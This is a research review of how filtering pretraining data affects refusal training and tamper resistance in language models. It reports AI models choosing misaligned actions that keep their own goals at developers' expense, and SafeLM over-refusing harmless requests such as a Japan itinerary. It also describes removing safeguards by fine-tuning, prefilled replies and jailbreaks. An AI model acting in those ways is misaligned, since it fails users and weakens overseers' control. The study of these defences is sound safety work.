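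The same ability can be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only, leaving everyone else with a model that lacks the knowledge. Circuit Breaking would undermine this arrangement because it would scramble the model's processing for an approved vaccine researcher as well as for an attacker. Refusal training might work better, since a model can in principle learn to refuse some users and answer others, but the team did not test this.

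No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by the open-book test, and even filtered models with Circuit Breaking answered well. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as a likely weak point of layered defences. The result is consistent with fine-tuning removing the Circuit Breaking and the test passage then supplying the information that filtering had kept out.

### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

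Fine-tuning a model on harmless data may be enough to remove a safeguard. Companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents, and earlier researchers found that this can accidentally remove safety training. To test for this effect, O'Brien and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning attack with the same settings but replaced the biothreat proxy papers with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

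Fine-tuning on the articles also undid both the standard and latent adversarial versions of Circuit Breaking in the unfiltered model, although the articles taught it nothing about biothreats. The model must already have had that knowledge. The filtered models had no hidden knowledge for the fine-tuning to uncover, and their scores did not change.

O'Brien and colleagues open their paper by quoting Jain and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Circuit Breaking seems to have worked like this on the unfiltered model. Its protection withstood several attacks made through the prompt, but training unrelated to biology removed it.

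Refusal training is also fine-tuning, so further fine-tuning would probably remove refusals from a filtered open-weight model just as easily, though the team did not test this. The resulting model would comply with requests but, because of the filter, would still know little about biothreats, making it safer than an unfiltered model with its refusals removed. Refusals would matter most when a user pastes in a hazardous passage, but a user who can fine-tune the model can remove them first. If the developer hosts the model and does not let users retrain it, users could not remove refusals this way, but they could still try jailbreaks.

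Later work on tamper resistance mostly supports the contrast between filtering and training added afterwards. *DETER* (2026) describes unlearning after pretraining as often brittle and filtering as substantially more durable, but it cites the EleutherAI results for the second point, so it adds little independent evidence. In their own experiments, the researchers filtered documents and also used gradient ascent during pretraining to make text on the target subject less probable. They measured durability by how many tokens of biomedical papers a model must train on before it predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered model does. Gradient ascent often damages general abilities when developers apply it to a finished model, but the researchers report gains from using it during pretraining.

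*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that a guarantee of tamper resistance must also limit what happens during the attack, including how the model changes as the attacker trains it. This applies to filtering too, because a model may lack certain knowledge and still learn it quickly. The EleutherAI team measured how quickly models learn the missing knowledge by running long attacks, so their evidence covers only those attacks.

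### Training on text that the filter removed

Circuit Breaking needs examples of harmful text because half of its objective is to change the model's response to that text. For a filtered model, those examples come from the subject the developer removed from the training data. Safety training therefore reintroduces a little of the filtered material, whether it uses Circuit Breaking or refusals.

This exposure should teach the model few facts, because Circuit Breaking rewards it for changing its activations rather than for predicting the harmful text, as pretraining does. Consistent with this, the filtered models with Circuit Breaking scored about as low on the ordinary knowledge tests as those without it, and they may have been slightly more resistant to later fine-tuning on proxy papers.

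Refusal training should teach the model little about biothreats, because developers usually train it to predict only the refusal. But training on the team's false biology papers showed that even text without correct facts can raise test scores. A request that spells out strains, techniques and quantities carries more information than a vague one, so developers could reduce the exposure by writing training requests that name a hazard without describing it.

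A developer who filters dangerous material out of the pretraining data must still collect and handle some of it, or a safer proxy, for the safety training. With a proxy, nobody knows in advance whether the training will carry over to the real hazard.

### Scrambling compared with refusing

These experiments answer part of the question about filtered models. A model pretrained without most biothreat text can still acquire a safety behaviour tied to that subject, and the behaviour can be specific enough to leave general knowledge nearly intact. In the open-book tests, the adapters reacted to hazardous abstracts in the prompt, which suggests that filtered models still have some internal representation of dangerous biology that later training can use.

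To refuse, a model has to recognise that it should decline a request and then write a coherent reply declining it. Circuit Breaking only requires the model's internal processing to go wrong. A chat model trained this way might produce a refusal, a muddled paragraph or a confident mistake, and the multiple-choice tests would score all of these in much the same way. A model that can no longer make sense of the questions can therefore appear safe on those tests by scoring 25%, the result expected from random guessing.

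The gap would narrow if a developer could detect when Circuit Breaking takes effect. Zou and colleagues found that activations often grow dramatically in size at that point, although the training does not directly control their size, and concluded that software could detect the change by inspecting the activations. A company hosting a model could then stop the reply and show a standard refusal message. Because the refusal would come from the surrounding software, the model would not need to have learned to refuse, but anyone running a downloaded copy could leave that software out.

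The open-book questions also differ from the requests a model would have to refuse, because they were exam questions built from scientific abstracts and written in the technical language of the proxy papers. A person seeking help might write a short, plain request with no blocked terms, or hide the purpose inside a story. Circuit Breaking that reacts to a dense virology abstract may not react to such requests, and refusal training would have to cover them too.

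### Later training of the released models

EleutherAI released its models, so other researchers could have added the missing refusal training. Four searches of a preprint server found no study of instruction tuning or refusal training on the biothreat-filtered versions. The searches did not cover blogs, news or model-sharing sites, where someone may have posted such a model without writing a paper. The closest published refusal experiment on filtered models, by Rathi and Radford, used medical questions and much smaller models.

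Among studies of EleutherAI's models, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to applying safety training to a biothreat-filtered model, but it started from the unfiltered baseline. Its co-authors include Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work. They took the baseline after its first 500 billion tokens, gave it a new final stage of pretraining, and then trained it to follow instructions. They also trained a model they call "Filtered", but its filter removed text about AI systems and did not target biology. They were testing whether a model trained on a lot of text about misbehaving AI behaves worse itself.

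The missing experiment might resemble their later training. They first fine-tuned each model on 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 safety examples from three public collections. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, on 270,000 pairs, including 26,000 about safety. They describe the safety data as aimed largely at misuse, including dangerous capabilities and toxicity. The fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 550 billion used in pretraining.

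Tice and colleagues set out to measure misaligned choices, not refusals. They gave models scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often each model chose the misaligned one, such as keeping its own goals at its developers' expense. After identical post-training, and with a prompt instructing them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered baseline model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for a model whose pretraining had included extra synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. Pretraining data can therefore affect how a model behaves after substantial safety training, at least on questions like these.

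Tice and colleagues found that a model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered baseline after the same later training. They suggest that training a model on documents about bad behaviour early may make the behaviour easier to train away later, which resembles the argument that a model needs to know about a hazard in order to refuse it. The result supports that argument only slightly in the case of biology, because choosing between two described actions takes no specialist knowledge, the researchers trained only one model of each kind, and some models stayed more misaligned after safety training when the documents were added late in pretraining instead.

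## Refusal training on models pretrained without medical text

Rathi and Radford ran the comparison that the biothreat studies left out, but they removed medical text instead of biothreat data. Medicine suited their small models. They note that tests such as WMDP require abilities that appear only in much larger models.

### Deciding which words are medical

Rathi and Radford took their definition of medicine mostly from the topics in three sets of medical exam questions. The definition covers symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs, devices, physiology, neurology and medical genetics. It also covers virology, immunology and disease, so the subjects closest to biothreats are part of the removed domain. The definition excludes public health, epidemiology, psychiatry, pregnancy and non-medical genetics.

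Labelling single tokens was harder, because nobody has a large body of text with every medical word marked. Rathi and Radford got their labels from the internals of another model, Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B. They used a ready-made sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable topic. This one had about 16,000 features. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After the researchers discarded features whose descriptions fitted poorly, 600 medical ones remained.

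They counted a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it at four or more standard deviations above their average. They required two because a general health feature may also respond to ordinary biochemistry. They then added any token next to a medical one if any medical feature responded to it at all, and repeated this step until no more tokens qualified. In the sentence about the island's doctor, "seasickness" might qualify by itself, while "treated" and "ginger" could probably qualify only through their neighbours.

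Running Gemma over a whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute. The researchers therefore labelled 128,000 documents this way and trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens from them. The classifier reads in both directions, because the words that show whether "virus" is a medical or a computer security term may come after it. Its labels differed from the feature-based ones on about 11% of tokens.

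For document filtering, the researchers trained a second classifier on the same documents, using whole-document labels from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It reached an F1 score of 0.94 on web documents, compared with 0.89 for the token classifier. The scores are not strictly comparable because the classifiers do different tasks, but they give no reason to think that a poor classifier explains the document filtering results.

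### How much medicine each model knew

The refusal experiment compared four models of 1.8 billion parameters: an unfiltered baseline and one model each trained with document filtering, loss masking and token removal. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They matched the baseline outside medicine, except that token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine that the researchers wanted to keep.

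The filtered models differed more clearly in their answers to open-ended questions. Rathi and Radford asked the chat versions health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the replies. Token filtering cut the share of correct replies to as little as a twentieth and the shares of relevant and coherent ones to about a third, while document filtering did less damage. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the baseline model named the bacterium and contaminated food. The document-filtered model also gave food as the source but named the wrong germs. The loss-masked model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the model trained with token removal described botulism as a kind of cell division.

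The models ranked in the same order on a relearning test. The researchers fine-tuned each one on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as the baseline did. For comparison, they also tested an unfiltered model after applying an unlearning method that randomises a model's internal processing of the target text. To catch up with the baseline, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model, the loss-masked model 3 times as many, and the model trained with token removal 13 times as many.

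If the older prediction is right, refusals should become rarer or less accurate in the same order, from the baseline to document filtering, then loss masking, then token removal.

### Training the models to refuse health questions

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the chat models on a mixture of two public datasets. They paired common health search queries from HealthSearchQA, such as whether lung cancer can be cured, with one-sentence refusals, and general instructions from Alpaca with ordinary answers. To test the models, they had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each reply to held-out requests from both datasets was a refusal. They ran the refusal training three times with different random seeds.

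The paper charts the refusal rates and compares them in the text. An appendix reports a variant in which the models learned to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence.

| Model | Refusing in a sentence | Refusing with one special token |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Refused Alpaca requests almost as often as medical questions | Refused slightly fewer medical questions than the baseline, and few Alpaca requests |
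| Loss masking | Refused slightly fewer medical questions than the baseline, with no notable refusals on Alpaca | About level with the baseline on medical questions |
| Token removal | Refused medical questions at about twice the baseline's rate, with no notable rise on Alpaca | Refused substantially more medical questions than the baseline |

The model that knew least about medicine refused medical questions most often, which counts against the older prediction. But the loss-masked model also knew far less than the baseline, and it refused no more often. Knowing less about medicine was therefore not enough to make refusal easier to learn, and the method of filtering mattered a great deal.

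A refusal rate cannot exceed 100%, so if token removal doubled it, the baseline refused at most about half of the held-out medical questions, even though it had been trained to refuse questions of exactly that kind. Lee and colleagues' plain refusal training did far better on a model nearly eight times the size. Rathi and Radford's refusal training was therefore weak, their models were too small to generalise well from it, or both. Longer training on more varied refusals might have raised the baseline's rate and narrowed the gap. The experiment measured how far a modest amount of refusal training carries over to new questions, rather than the best that each model could do.

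The three seeds account for chance differences in refusal training but not between pretraining runs, so a single unlucky pretraining run could explain part of the document-filtered model's poor result.

### Document filtering and the form of the refusal

When the models refused in sentences, document filtering appeared to do more harm than good. The document-filtered model refused general requests almost as often as medical ones, so it would score not far above zero on the selectivity measure with Alpaca as the benign set, and a developer could not release it as a chatbot. When the models refused with the special token, the same kind of filtering came close to the baseline.

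Rathi and Radford describe the two sets of results as similar. That is fair for token removal, which beat the baseline both times, but it understates how much the results for document filtering changed. The main contrast, in which filtering tokens helps refusal and filtering documents harms it, holds only for refusals written as sentences. With the special token, document filtering was only slightly worse than no filtering.

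A likely reason is that the special token requires only one decision, at the start of the reply, and has no other use. A refusal sentence consists of ordinary words that also appear in other replies, so training a model to write such sentences may push all its replies towards refusal. Any model could have this problem, but the baseline was less prone to it than the document-filtered model, and the experiment does not identify why.

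Because the model assigns the special token a probability, a developer can set the threshold at which the system refuses and change it later without retraining. Researchers could vary this threshold to check whether token removal made a model better at recognising medical questions or only more likely to refuse.

Suppose that a model gives every request a score for how strongly it calls for refusal. The scores for medical questions average 3 and those for general requests average 0, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. (All of these figures are invented.)

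| The model refuses requests that score above | Medical questions refused | General requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 31% | 0.02% |
| 2.7 | 62% | 0.3% |

Lowering the refusal threshold from 3.5 to 2.7 doubles refusals of medical requests, while refusals of general requests rise too little to detect in a test of ordinary size. The model gets no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. A lower threshold could also explain the doubling that Rathi and Radford observed.

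A plausible cause of such a change is that refusal training had to override the baseline's fluent answers to most health questions, while the model trained with token removal had no good answers to override. Comparing the models at many settings of the special token would help separate this effect from better recognition. So would testing them on questions closer to medicine than Alpaca's instructions, such as questions about plant diseases or cell biology.

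### Recognising what was never in the training data

Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model learns to separate trained tokens from untrained ones. This fits the gap between the two token methods if the relevant difference is whether the words appeared in the model's pretraining input. Loss masking left medical tokens in the input, where the model could use them to predict the unflagged words that followed, so it had processed the vocabulary of a typical health question many times before refusal training. Token removal replaced most of those words with a blank, so they were new to the model when they appeared in a user's question.

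However, token removal leaves few tokens entirely untrained, because the filter flags words in context and the model still sees most of the same words in other settings. When Rathi and Radford asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models interpreted "cold" in terms of temperature, and one defined it as a lack of heat. The models had learned the word without its medical meaning. A question is probably unfamiliar to a model more often because of its combination of words than because of any single word, and a question made of common words may give little sign that it belongs to the removed domain.

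### What the probes found

To test whether filtered models can still recognise medicine, Rathi and Radford used linear probes. A probe takes the activations h that a model computes for a token and estimates the probability that the token is medical:

p(medical) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples and leave the model unchanged. If a probe this simple classifies new tokens well, the model's activations already separate the two categories.

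The researchers trained probes on about 2 million labelled tokens from academic papers and web pages, testing every layer of each model. Some of the non-medical text was close to medicine, since the papers covered biology and chemistry as well as physics and philosophy. Probes on the filtered models were only slightly worse at identifying medical text than those on the baseline. The gap was larger for small models trained with token filtering, but it closed as model size increased. A model can therefore recognise medical text with almost no usable medical knowledge, which is the study's clearest evidence against the claim that a model must know a subject to recognise it.

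The document-filtered model's activations also separated medical text from other text, which makes its refusals of Alpaca requests more surprising. Training the model to refuse in sentences did not lead it to use this distinction when refusing.

If the models recognise medicine by its unfamiliarity, they should have trouble telling one medical subject from another. Rathi and Radford tested this with neurology and infectious disease papers from medRxiv, a site where researchers post medical papers before peer review. Token-filtered models separated either subject from non-medical text about as well as the baseline did. They were substantially worse than the baseline at separating the two subjects from each other, and also worse than models trained with document filtering.

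The second probe test used models of 61 million parameters, about a thirtieth the size of those in the refusal experiment. The small token-filtered models were also the weak ones on the first test, so larger models might separate neurology from infectious disease better. A linear probe also finds only distinctions that a weighted sum of the model's activations can express, and fine-tuning might bring out others. The finding fits Rathi and Radford's explanation well, but it is weak evidence about what large models cannot learn.

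### Telling dangerous virology from benign virology

The removed medical text includes virology, so a model that refused anything unfamiliar would be as likely to refuse a request to explain a vaccine as a request to explain how to culture a virus.

Biosecurity requires a finer distinction than the one between neurology and infectious disease, which involve different organs, symptoms and vocabulary. A question about how a flu vaccine produces immunity and a request for help making flu evade that immunity share most of their terms. If token-filtered models struggle with the easier distinction, they will probably struggle more with the harder one, at least when the filter has removed both kinds of text.

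The obvious remedy is to narrow the filter. If the developer removed only dangerous virology, the model would be familiar with the material in vaccine questions but not in hazardous ones, so its refusals would follow the boundary of the filter. But Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filters are hard to get right for dual-use information, where the same facts serve good and bad ends. The EleutherAI blocklist includes the term "inactivated vaccine", which shows how easily a cautious filter catches harmless text.

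Adding benign virology questions with proper answers to the refusal training would help a filtered model less than an unfiltered one. A model that was never trained on text about vaccines cannot learn to explain them in general from a few hundred answered questions. It may learn to produce confident guesses, like the filtered models' replies about botulism. To answer well, it would have to be trained on the missing text.

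Rathi and Radford do suggest restoring dual-use text, though for another purpose. A company could offer the public a filtered model and give vetted users a version with the text restored. They think this would cost the developer fairly little, because most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training. In their tests, starting the filter 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective. The same method might restore text on vaccines and ordinary virology for everyone, so that only the hazardous material is unfamiliar to the model. The difficulty is that hazardous ability could return with the benign text, and they did not measure how much would.

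### From medicine to biothreats

O'Brien and colleagues and the Anthropic team both filtered whole documents. In the medical experiment, only token removal improved refusal, so that improvement is weak evidence about their models. The nearest medical equivalent is the document-filtered model, which ranged from slightly worse than the baseline to unusable, depending on the form of the refusal. However, document-filtered models were better than token-filtered ones at telling one medical subject from another, and a model trained to refuse biothreat requests would need that ability to keep answering benign questions.

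Medicine is also a far broader subject. Rathi and Radford's classifier flagged more than twice as large a share of documents as EleutherAI's strong filter, and nearly twenty times as large a share as its loosest one. A model may easily detect that a whole field is missing. If only the hazardous part of virology is removed, most of the vocabulary remains in textbooks, news stories and patient leaflets, and a question about the removed part may look much like a question about the rest. If the model can detect this gap, its smaller size should help, because fewer benign questions would fall into it.

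The health questions were harmless, so Rathi and Radford's models could recognize which ones to refuse only by their topic. But some biothreat requests reveal a malicious purpose. A model pretrained without virology text would still have read about murder and poisoning, and might well refuse someone who announces a plan to infect a city. Refusal may therefore be easier to teach for openly malicious requests than the medical results suggest. It is harder to teach for technical questions asked without a stated reason, where a filtered model also has to rely on topic alone.

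The medical experiment also didn't test attempts to get around the refusals. Rathi and Radford write that their results suggest safeguards from pretraining and later training can compound, and they recommend using both. The refusal experiment supports this for ordinary questions asked straightforwardly. But a person seeking a weapon can reword a request until it uses only common terms, and the replies about the cold suggest that unfamiliarity would then be a poor guide to what to refuse. The filtered model would still lack the knowledge to answer, unless the person included that knowledge in the prompt.

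To get the benefit of token removal for biothreats, a developer would need token-level labels for biothreat text. Rathi and Radford warn that autoencoders for small models may lack features specific enough to supply them. For medicine, they found that a token classifier trained on rough labels, where every token gets the label of its document or sentence, filtered only slightly less effectively than one trained on detailed labels. The WMDP team's collection of biothreat proxy papers already has rough labels of this kind. But when Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

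## Refusal after toxic or harmful text is filtered out

Developers filtered pretraining data for toxic language years before anyone filtered it for biology. For the T5 model, Google's researchers removed every web page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. Most of the evidence that removing harmful text can make later safety training less effective comes from research on filters like this. These studies used models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and filtered out abuse and generally harmful text, not scientific knowledge.

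### Recognising toxicity after a toxicity filter

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on differently prepared versions of two public text collections. They filtered for toxicity with the Perspective API, a classifier that scores from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to contain insults, obscenity, threats or attacks on identity groups. They tried five cutoffs on C4, a large collection of web pages, which removed between 2% and 39% of the training data. They also tried an "inverse" filter, which removed the least toxic 8%.

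Longpre and colleagues gave their models no safety training. They fine-tuned each model on public sets of labelled examples to classify text as toxic or harmless, then tested it on new examples. The most heavily filtered models generated the least toxic text but were the worst at this classification task. The models trained with the inverse filter classified text best on every test set.

All the models had the same fine-tuning, so the differences came from pretraining. Labelled examples of the kind of text the filter had removed did not close the gap. This matters for refusal because a model in refusal training also has to learn from a limited number of examples which requests are harmful.

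The loss of recognition was probably modest. In a related experiment, Longpre and colleagues removed sources from the Pile, the other collection. Removing OpenWeb, which made up about 7% of the data and contained a lot of toxic text, lowered labelling scores by 1.5% on average, while removing books lowered them by 1.3%.

Documents that the toxicity classifier rated highly toxic also tended to be better written than the rest, partly because books contain a lot of strong language. A toxicity filter that kept 76% of C4 lowered models' scores on ordinary question answering by 2.0% on average. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the smaller quantity of data may be responsible. But a filter for writing quality that kept only 73% of C4 raised the same average by 1.2%, so the kind of text removed evidently mattered more than the amount.

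### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to a clean corpus instead of filtering it out. They trained models of about a billion parameters on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the clean text at about 20 billion tokens and raised 4chan's share of the total from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models on each mixture.

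Their reason for expecting toxic text to help is geometric. A language model seems to represent many concepts as directions in its activations, and because it has more concepts than activations, some directions must overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues measure the overlap for a concept i as

entanglement(i) = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with the concept of anger. (These figures are invented.) Pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity then also moves it 8 units away from anger, and it may no longer write a convincing quarrel. With an entanglement of 0.2, the side effect is 2 units.

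The first test of this idea used a tiny model that had only four activations per token to represent twelve patterns. Patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell sharply as the researchers added more examples. If the same holds for biology, filtering out most text on hazardous virology may leave the model's representation of it overlapping with that of ordinary virology. Training the model to refuse requests about hazardous virology would then cause over-refusal of ordinary virology questions.

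In the larger models, the researchers fitted a probe to each attention head (a part of a layer that gathers information from earlier tokens) to see how well it separated toxic from harmless statements. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The gain was clearer among the best heads, the ones that matter for steering, a technique that shifts a model's activations away from an unwanted direction as it generates text.

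Li, Chen and colleagues compared steering with prompting the model to be respectful, ordinary instruction tuning, and direct preference optimisation. They used the Perspective API to score the toxicity of replies to 3,000 test prompts from 0 to 100. They also measured the average pretraining loss on ordinary web text, which rises when a treatment damages the model's general ability.

| Treatment | Clean data: toxicity | Clean data: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
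|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.27 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 2.71 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.86 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment and less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and reduced its general ability much less. The benefit of adding 4chan data peaked at around 10% for steering. With more 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic again but stayed less toxic than the clean model.

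Refusal training most resembles instruction tuning, which the 4chan data helped least, by less than two points. The comparison is imperfect because the tuning examples taught general instruction-following, not refusal. The data helped direct preference optimisation, which developers also use for safety, by more than eleven points.

The researchers also ran an automated jailbreak on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded on 80% of requests against the clean model and 82% against the model with 10% 4chan data. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. This 15-request difference is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's general ability more than the clean model's, and some attacks may have failed because the replies were incoherent.

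These experiments support the idea that a model can more easily learn to avoid what it has seen. They are weaker evidence against filtering, because an unfiltered web corpus would not be a tenth 4chan.

### Training only on the safest pages

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing an actual filter. Two classifiers scored the risk of web documents from 0 (harmless) to 5, and the researchers used the higher score. They pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters, one on the raw data and one only on documents that scored 0. All the models went through the same instruction tuning, in which about a tenth of the examples taught refusal.

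The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems to see whether they would keep refusing after harmless further training. Afterwards they measured attack success, the share of harmful prompts from public collections that a model complied with.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
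| The same, plus rewritten versions of documents that scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues based on documents that scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons based on those dialogues | 20.0% |

Filtering alone therefore left the model five points more compliant with harmful requests than no filtering. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. But the filter also removed every document with even a slight risk score, and they warn that training only on the safe subset could greatly reduce factual coverage. A generally weaker model may also retain less of its safety training.

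The five points measure how well refusals lasted, not how well the model learned them. Maini and colleagues report near-zero attack success straight after safety training for the standard model and the one with the full set of safety measures, although they also say that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled during the mathematics training, which would put its starting point nearer 10%. They did not include the model with filtering alone in that comparison, so it does not show whether that model learned to refuse as readily as the standard one.

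Some remedies in the table carry over to biology better than others. Maini and colleagues rewrote risky documents to add context while keeping their facts. For example, a page about lynching postcards became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. This suits history, where the facts themselves are not hazardous, but a laboratory protocol rewritten this way would still contain the dangerous instructions.

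Refusal dialogues are a better fit because they don't need to contain technical detail. Each one shows a user making a harmful request and an assistant declining it with a reason. The categories that Maini and colleagues name include fraud, malware and harassment but not biological weapons. A developer could add dialogues about pathogens to a filtered corpus, giving the model far more examples of refusing such requests than later fine-tuning provides. This would be a useful experiment because the original dialogues cut attack success by 8.5 points beyond the reduction from the rewritten documents.

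### Over-refusal in the released model

Maini and colleagues released SafeLM, a model that combines the filter with all the measures in the table and with special tokens that mark unsafe passages during pretraining. In their paper's introduction, they mention a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal, but in the results section they report no such loss on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful.

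Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, later tested SafeLM on ordinary instructions and described its over-refusal as severe. For example, it refused to write an itinerary for a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, on the grounds that the style was inappropriate for the trip. It also refused to help advertise nappies because it would not promote children's products.

The figures are less dramatic than the examples. On 300 general instructions, a language model judge rated 88.66% of SafeLM's replies helpful, compared with 93.67% for a standard model of the same size. The gap is 15 replies, or a little over two standard errors. The gap was larger on a test of following explicit instructions, such as leaving out commas, where SafeLM scored 13.12% and the standard model 27.36%. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute this to over-refusal too, though a model can also fail such a test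 by answering carelessly.

SafeLM's behaviour is poor evidence about the effect of filtering alone, because the model also saw many refusals during pretraining, which could easily have taught it to refuse too much. It also refused far less indiscriminately than Rathi and Radford's document-filtered medical model.

### Jailbreaking the filtered models

Maini's results appeared to conflict with the finding that filtering protects against biothreat misuse, so O'Brien and colleagues tested two of Maini's models. One was the unfiltered baseline, and the other was pretrained on data that Maini's team had filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. Both models were already instruction-tuned.

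The team attacked the models through the prompt, through their activations, and by fine-tuning them on harmful examples for about 1,200 steps. Another language model graded the replies to 250 new harmful requests. The team repeated the tests after adding further defences, including Circuit Breaking.

On average, the filtered versions were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and the improvement was inconsistent. They were substantially more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. Neither model was easy to break with the other attacks. Circuit Breaking protected both, so safety training added after pretraining protected these models more than the filter did. O'Brien and colleagues caution that models this small may not represent larger ones.

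A low score could mean either a refusal or a failed attempt to help, because the judge graded both whether the model tried to comply and how well it succeeded. This matters little for toxic requests, since almost any model can write an insult. It matters much more for biology, where a model may try to help but lack the knowledge to do so.

### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues suggest reconciling the two sets of results by distinguishing knowledge from propensity. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, and a model that never reads them cannot acquire it any other way. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as being abusive, and needs no precise knowledge. They speculate that models need to see harmful text to avoid harmful behaviour when that behaviour comes from a propensity, but not when it depends on precise knowledge.

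The results on toxicity fit the hypothesis. A model that Li, Chen and colleagues trained only on C4, which they treated as clean, still scored 41.40 for toxicity. The words and attitudes that make up an insult appear in novels, news reports and arguments about football, so no realistic filter can remove them all. An enzyme's role in a particular virus may appear in only a few dozen papers, which would be easier to filter out.

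No single experiment has tested the hypothesis for both knowledge and propensities, however. The evidence on knowledge comes mainly from multiple-choice tests of 6.9-billion-parameter models, and the evidence on propensities from jailbreaks of models a quarter of that size. These experiments used different models, filters and measurements, and any of those differences could explain part of the contrast.

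An experiment by Li, Tang and colleagues complicates the part about knowledge. They invented a fictional world of drugs and health outcomes, and trained 135-million-parameter models on statements about which drug causes what. They allowed statements that went from a drug to its effect, such as "drug B leads to heart failure", because a patient might ask about side effects. They treated the reverse, naming a drug that causes heart failure, as harmful because someone who wants to hurt another person might ask for it.

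One filter removed only the harmful statements. After refusal training, the model refused direct requests for a harmful drug, as did every other model in the comparison. But when the researchers wrote the start of its reply, it named a correct drug in 30.6% of cases. This rose to 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. The model had inferred the reverse facts from the permitted ones. A broader filter, which removed every statement about a harmful outcome, cut both figures to almost zero. It also lowered accuracy on permitted questions from 73.46% to 53.89%, partly because some of those questions were about side effects.

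A filter on hazardous knowledge therefore works only if the model cannot infer what was removed from the remaining text. Real virology has many more links between harmless and hazardous facts than a toy world does, but inferring one from the other is also much harder than reversing a sentence. The experiment provides less evidence about whether lacking hazardous knowledge makes a model more or less likely to refuse, because all the models refused direct requests and the test was too easy to distinguish them.

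### Filtering text about misbehaving AI

Tice and colleagues measured a propensity directly, with a choice-of-action test, and got a result that the hypothesis does not predict. Their filter removed documents about AI systems, along with unflattering portrayals of other non-human minds such as the computer HAL 9000. It flagged 9.30% of the documents in the main pretraining corpus.

Before any further training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on questions drawn from articles about AI safety, compared with 31% for the filtered model. On questions drawn from textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%. Filtering changed how the model tended to behave, and this change did not involve precise knowledge.

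Adding text worked better than removing it. Synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, making up about 1% of the training data, cut the two rates to 9% and 6%. Combining the documents with the filter gave results comparable to using the documents alone. Maini and colleagues similarly found that adding refusal dialogues and moral lessons helped more than filtering out harmful text.

The filter's advantage before safety training only roughly predicts its advantage in a finished assistant. Tice and colleagues found that the same later training reduced the effects of the pretraining data but did not remove them, and that the filtered model still chose misaligned actions substantially more often than the one with the added documents. They also note that their safety examples mostly concerned misuse, while their test concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Safety training aimed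 at the tested behaviour might have left smaller differences.

This could fit the hypothesis if the effect of filtering depends on how widely the source text for a propensity is spread. A tendency to be abusive draws on text throughout the corpus, whereas a model's idea of how an AI assistant behaves may come from a much narrower set of documents, which a filter can remove. A need for precise knowledge is only one reason the source text might be confined to a narrow set.

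### Refusing is itself a propensity

O'Brien and colleagues list attempting to comply with harmful requests as an example of a propensity. Refusing is the opposite tendency, so by their account a biothreat filter should keep a model ignorant of biothreats without making it more likely to refuse. Their hypothesis explains the low WMDP-Bio scores of their filtered models, but doesn't settle whether refusal training would work better, worse or equally well on them.

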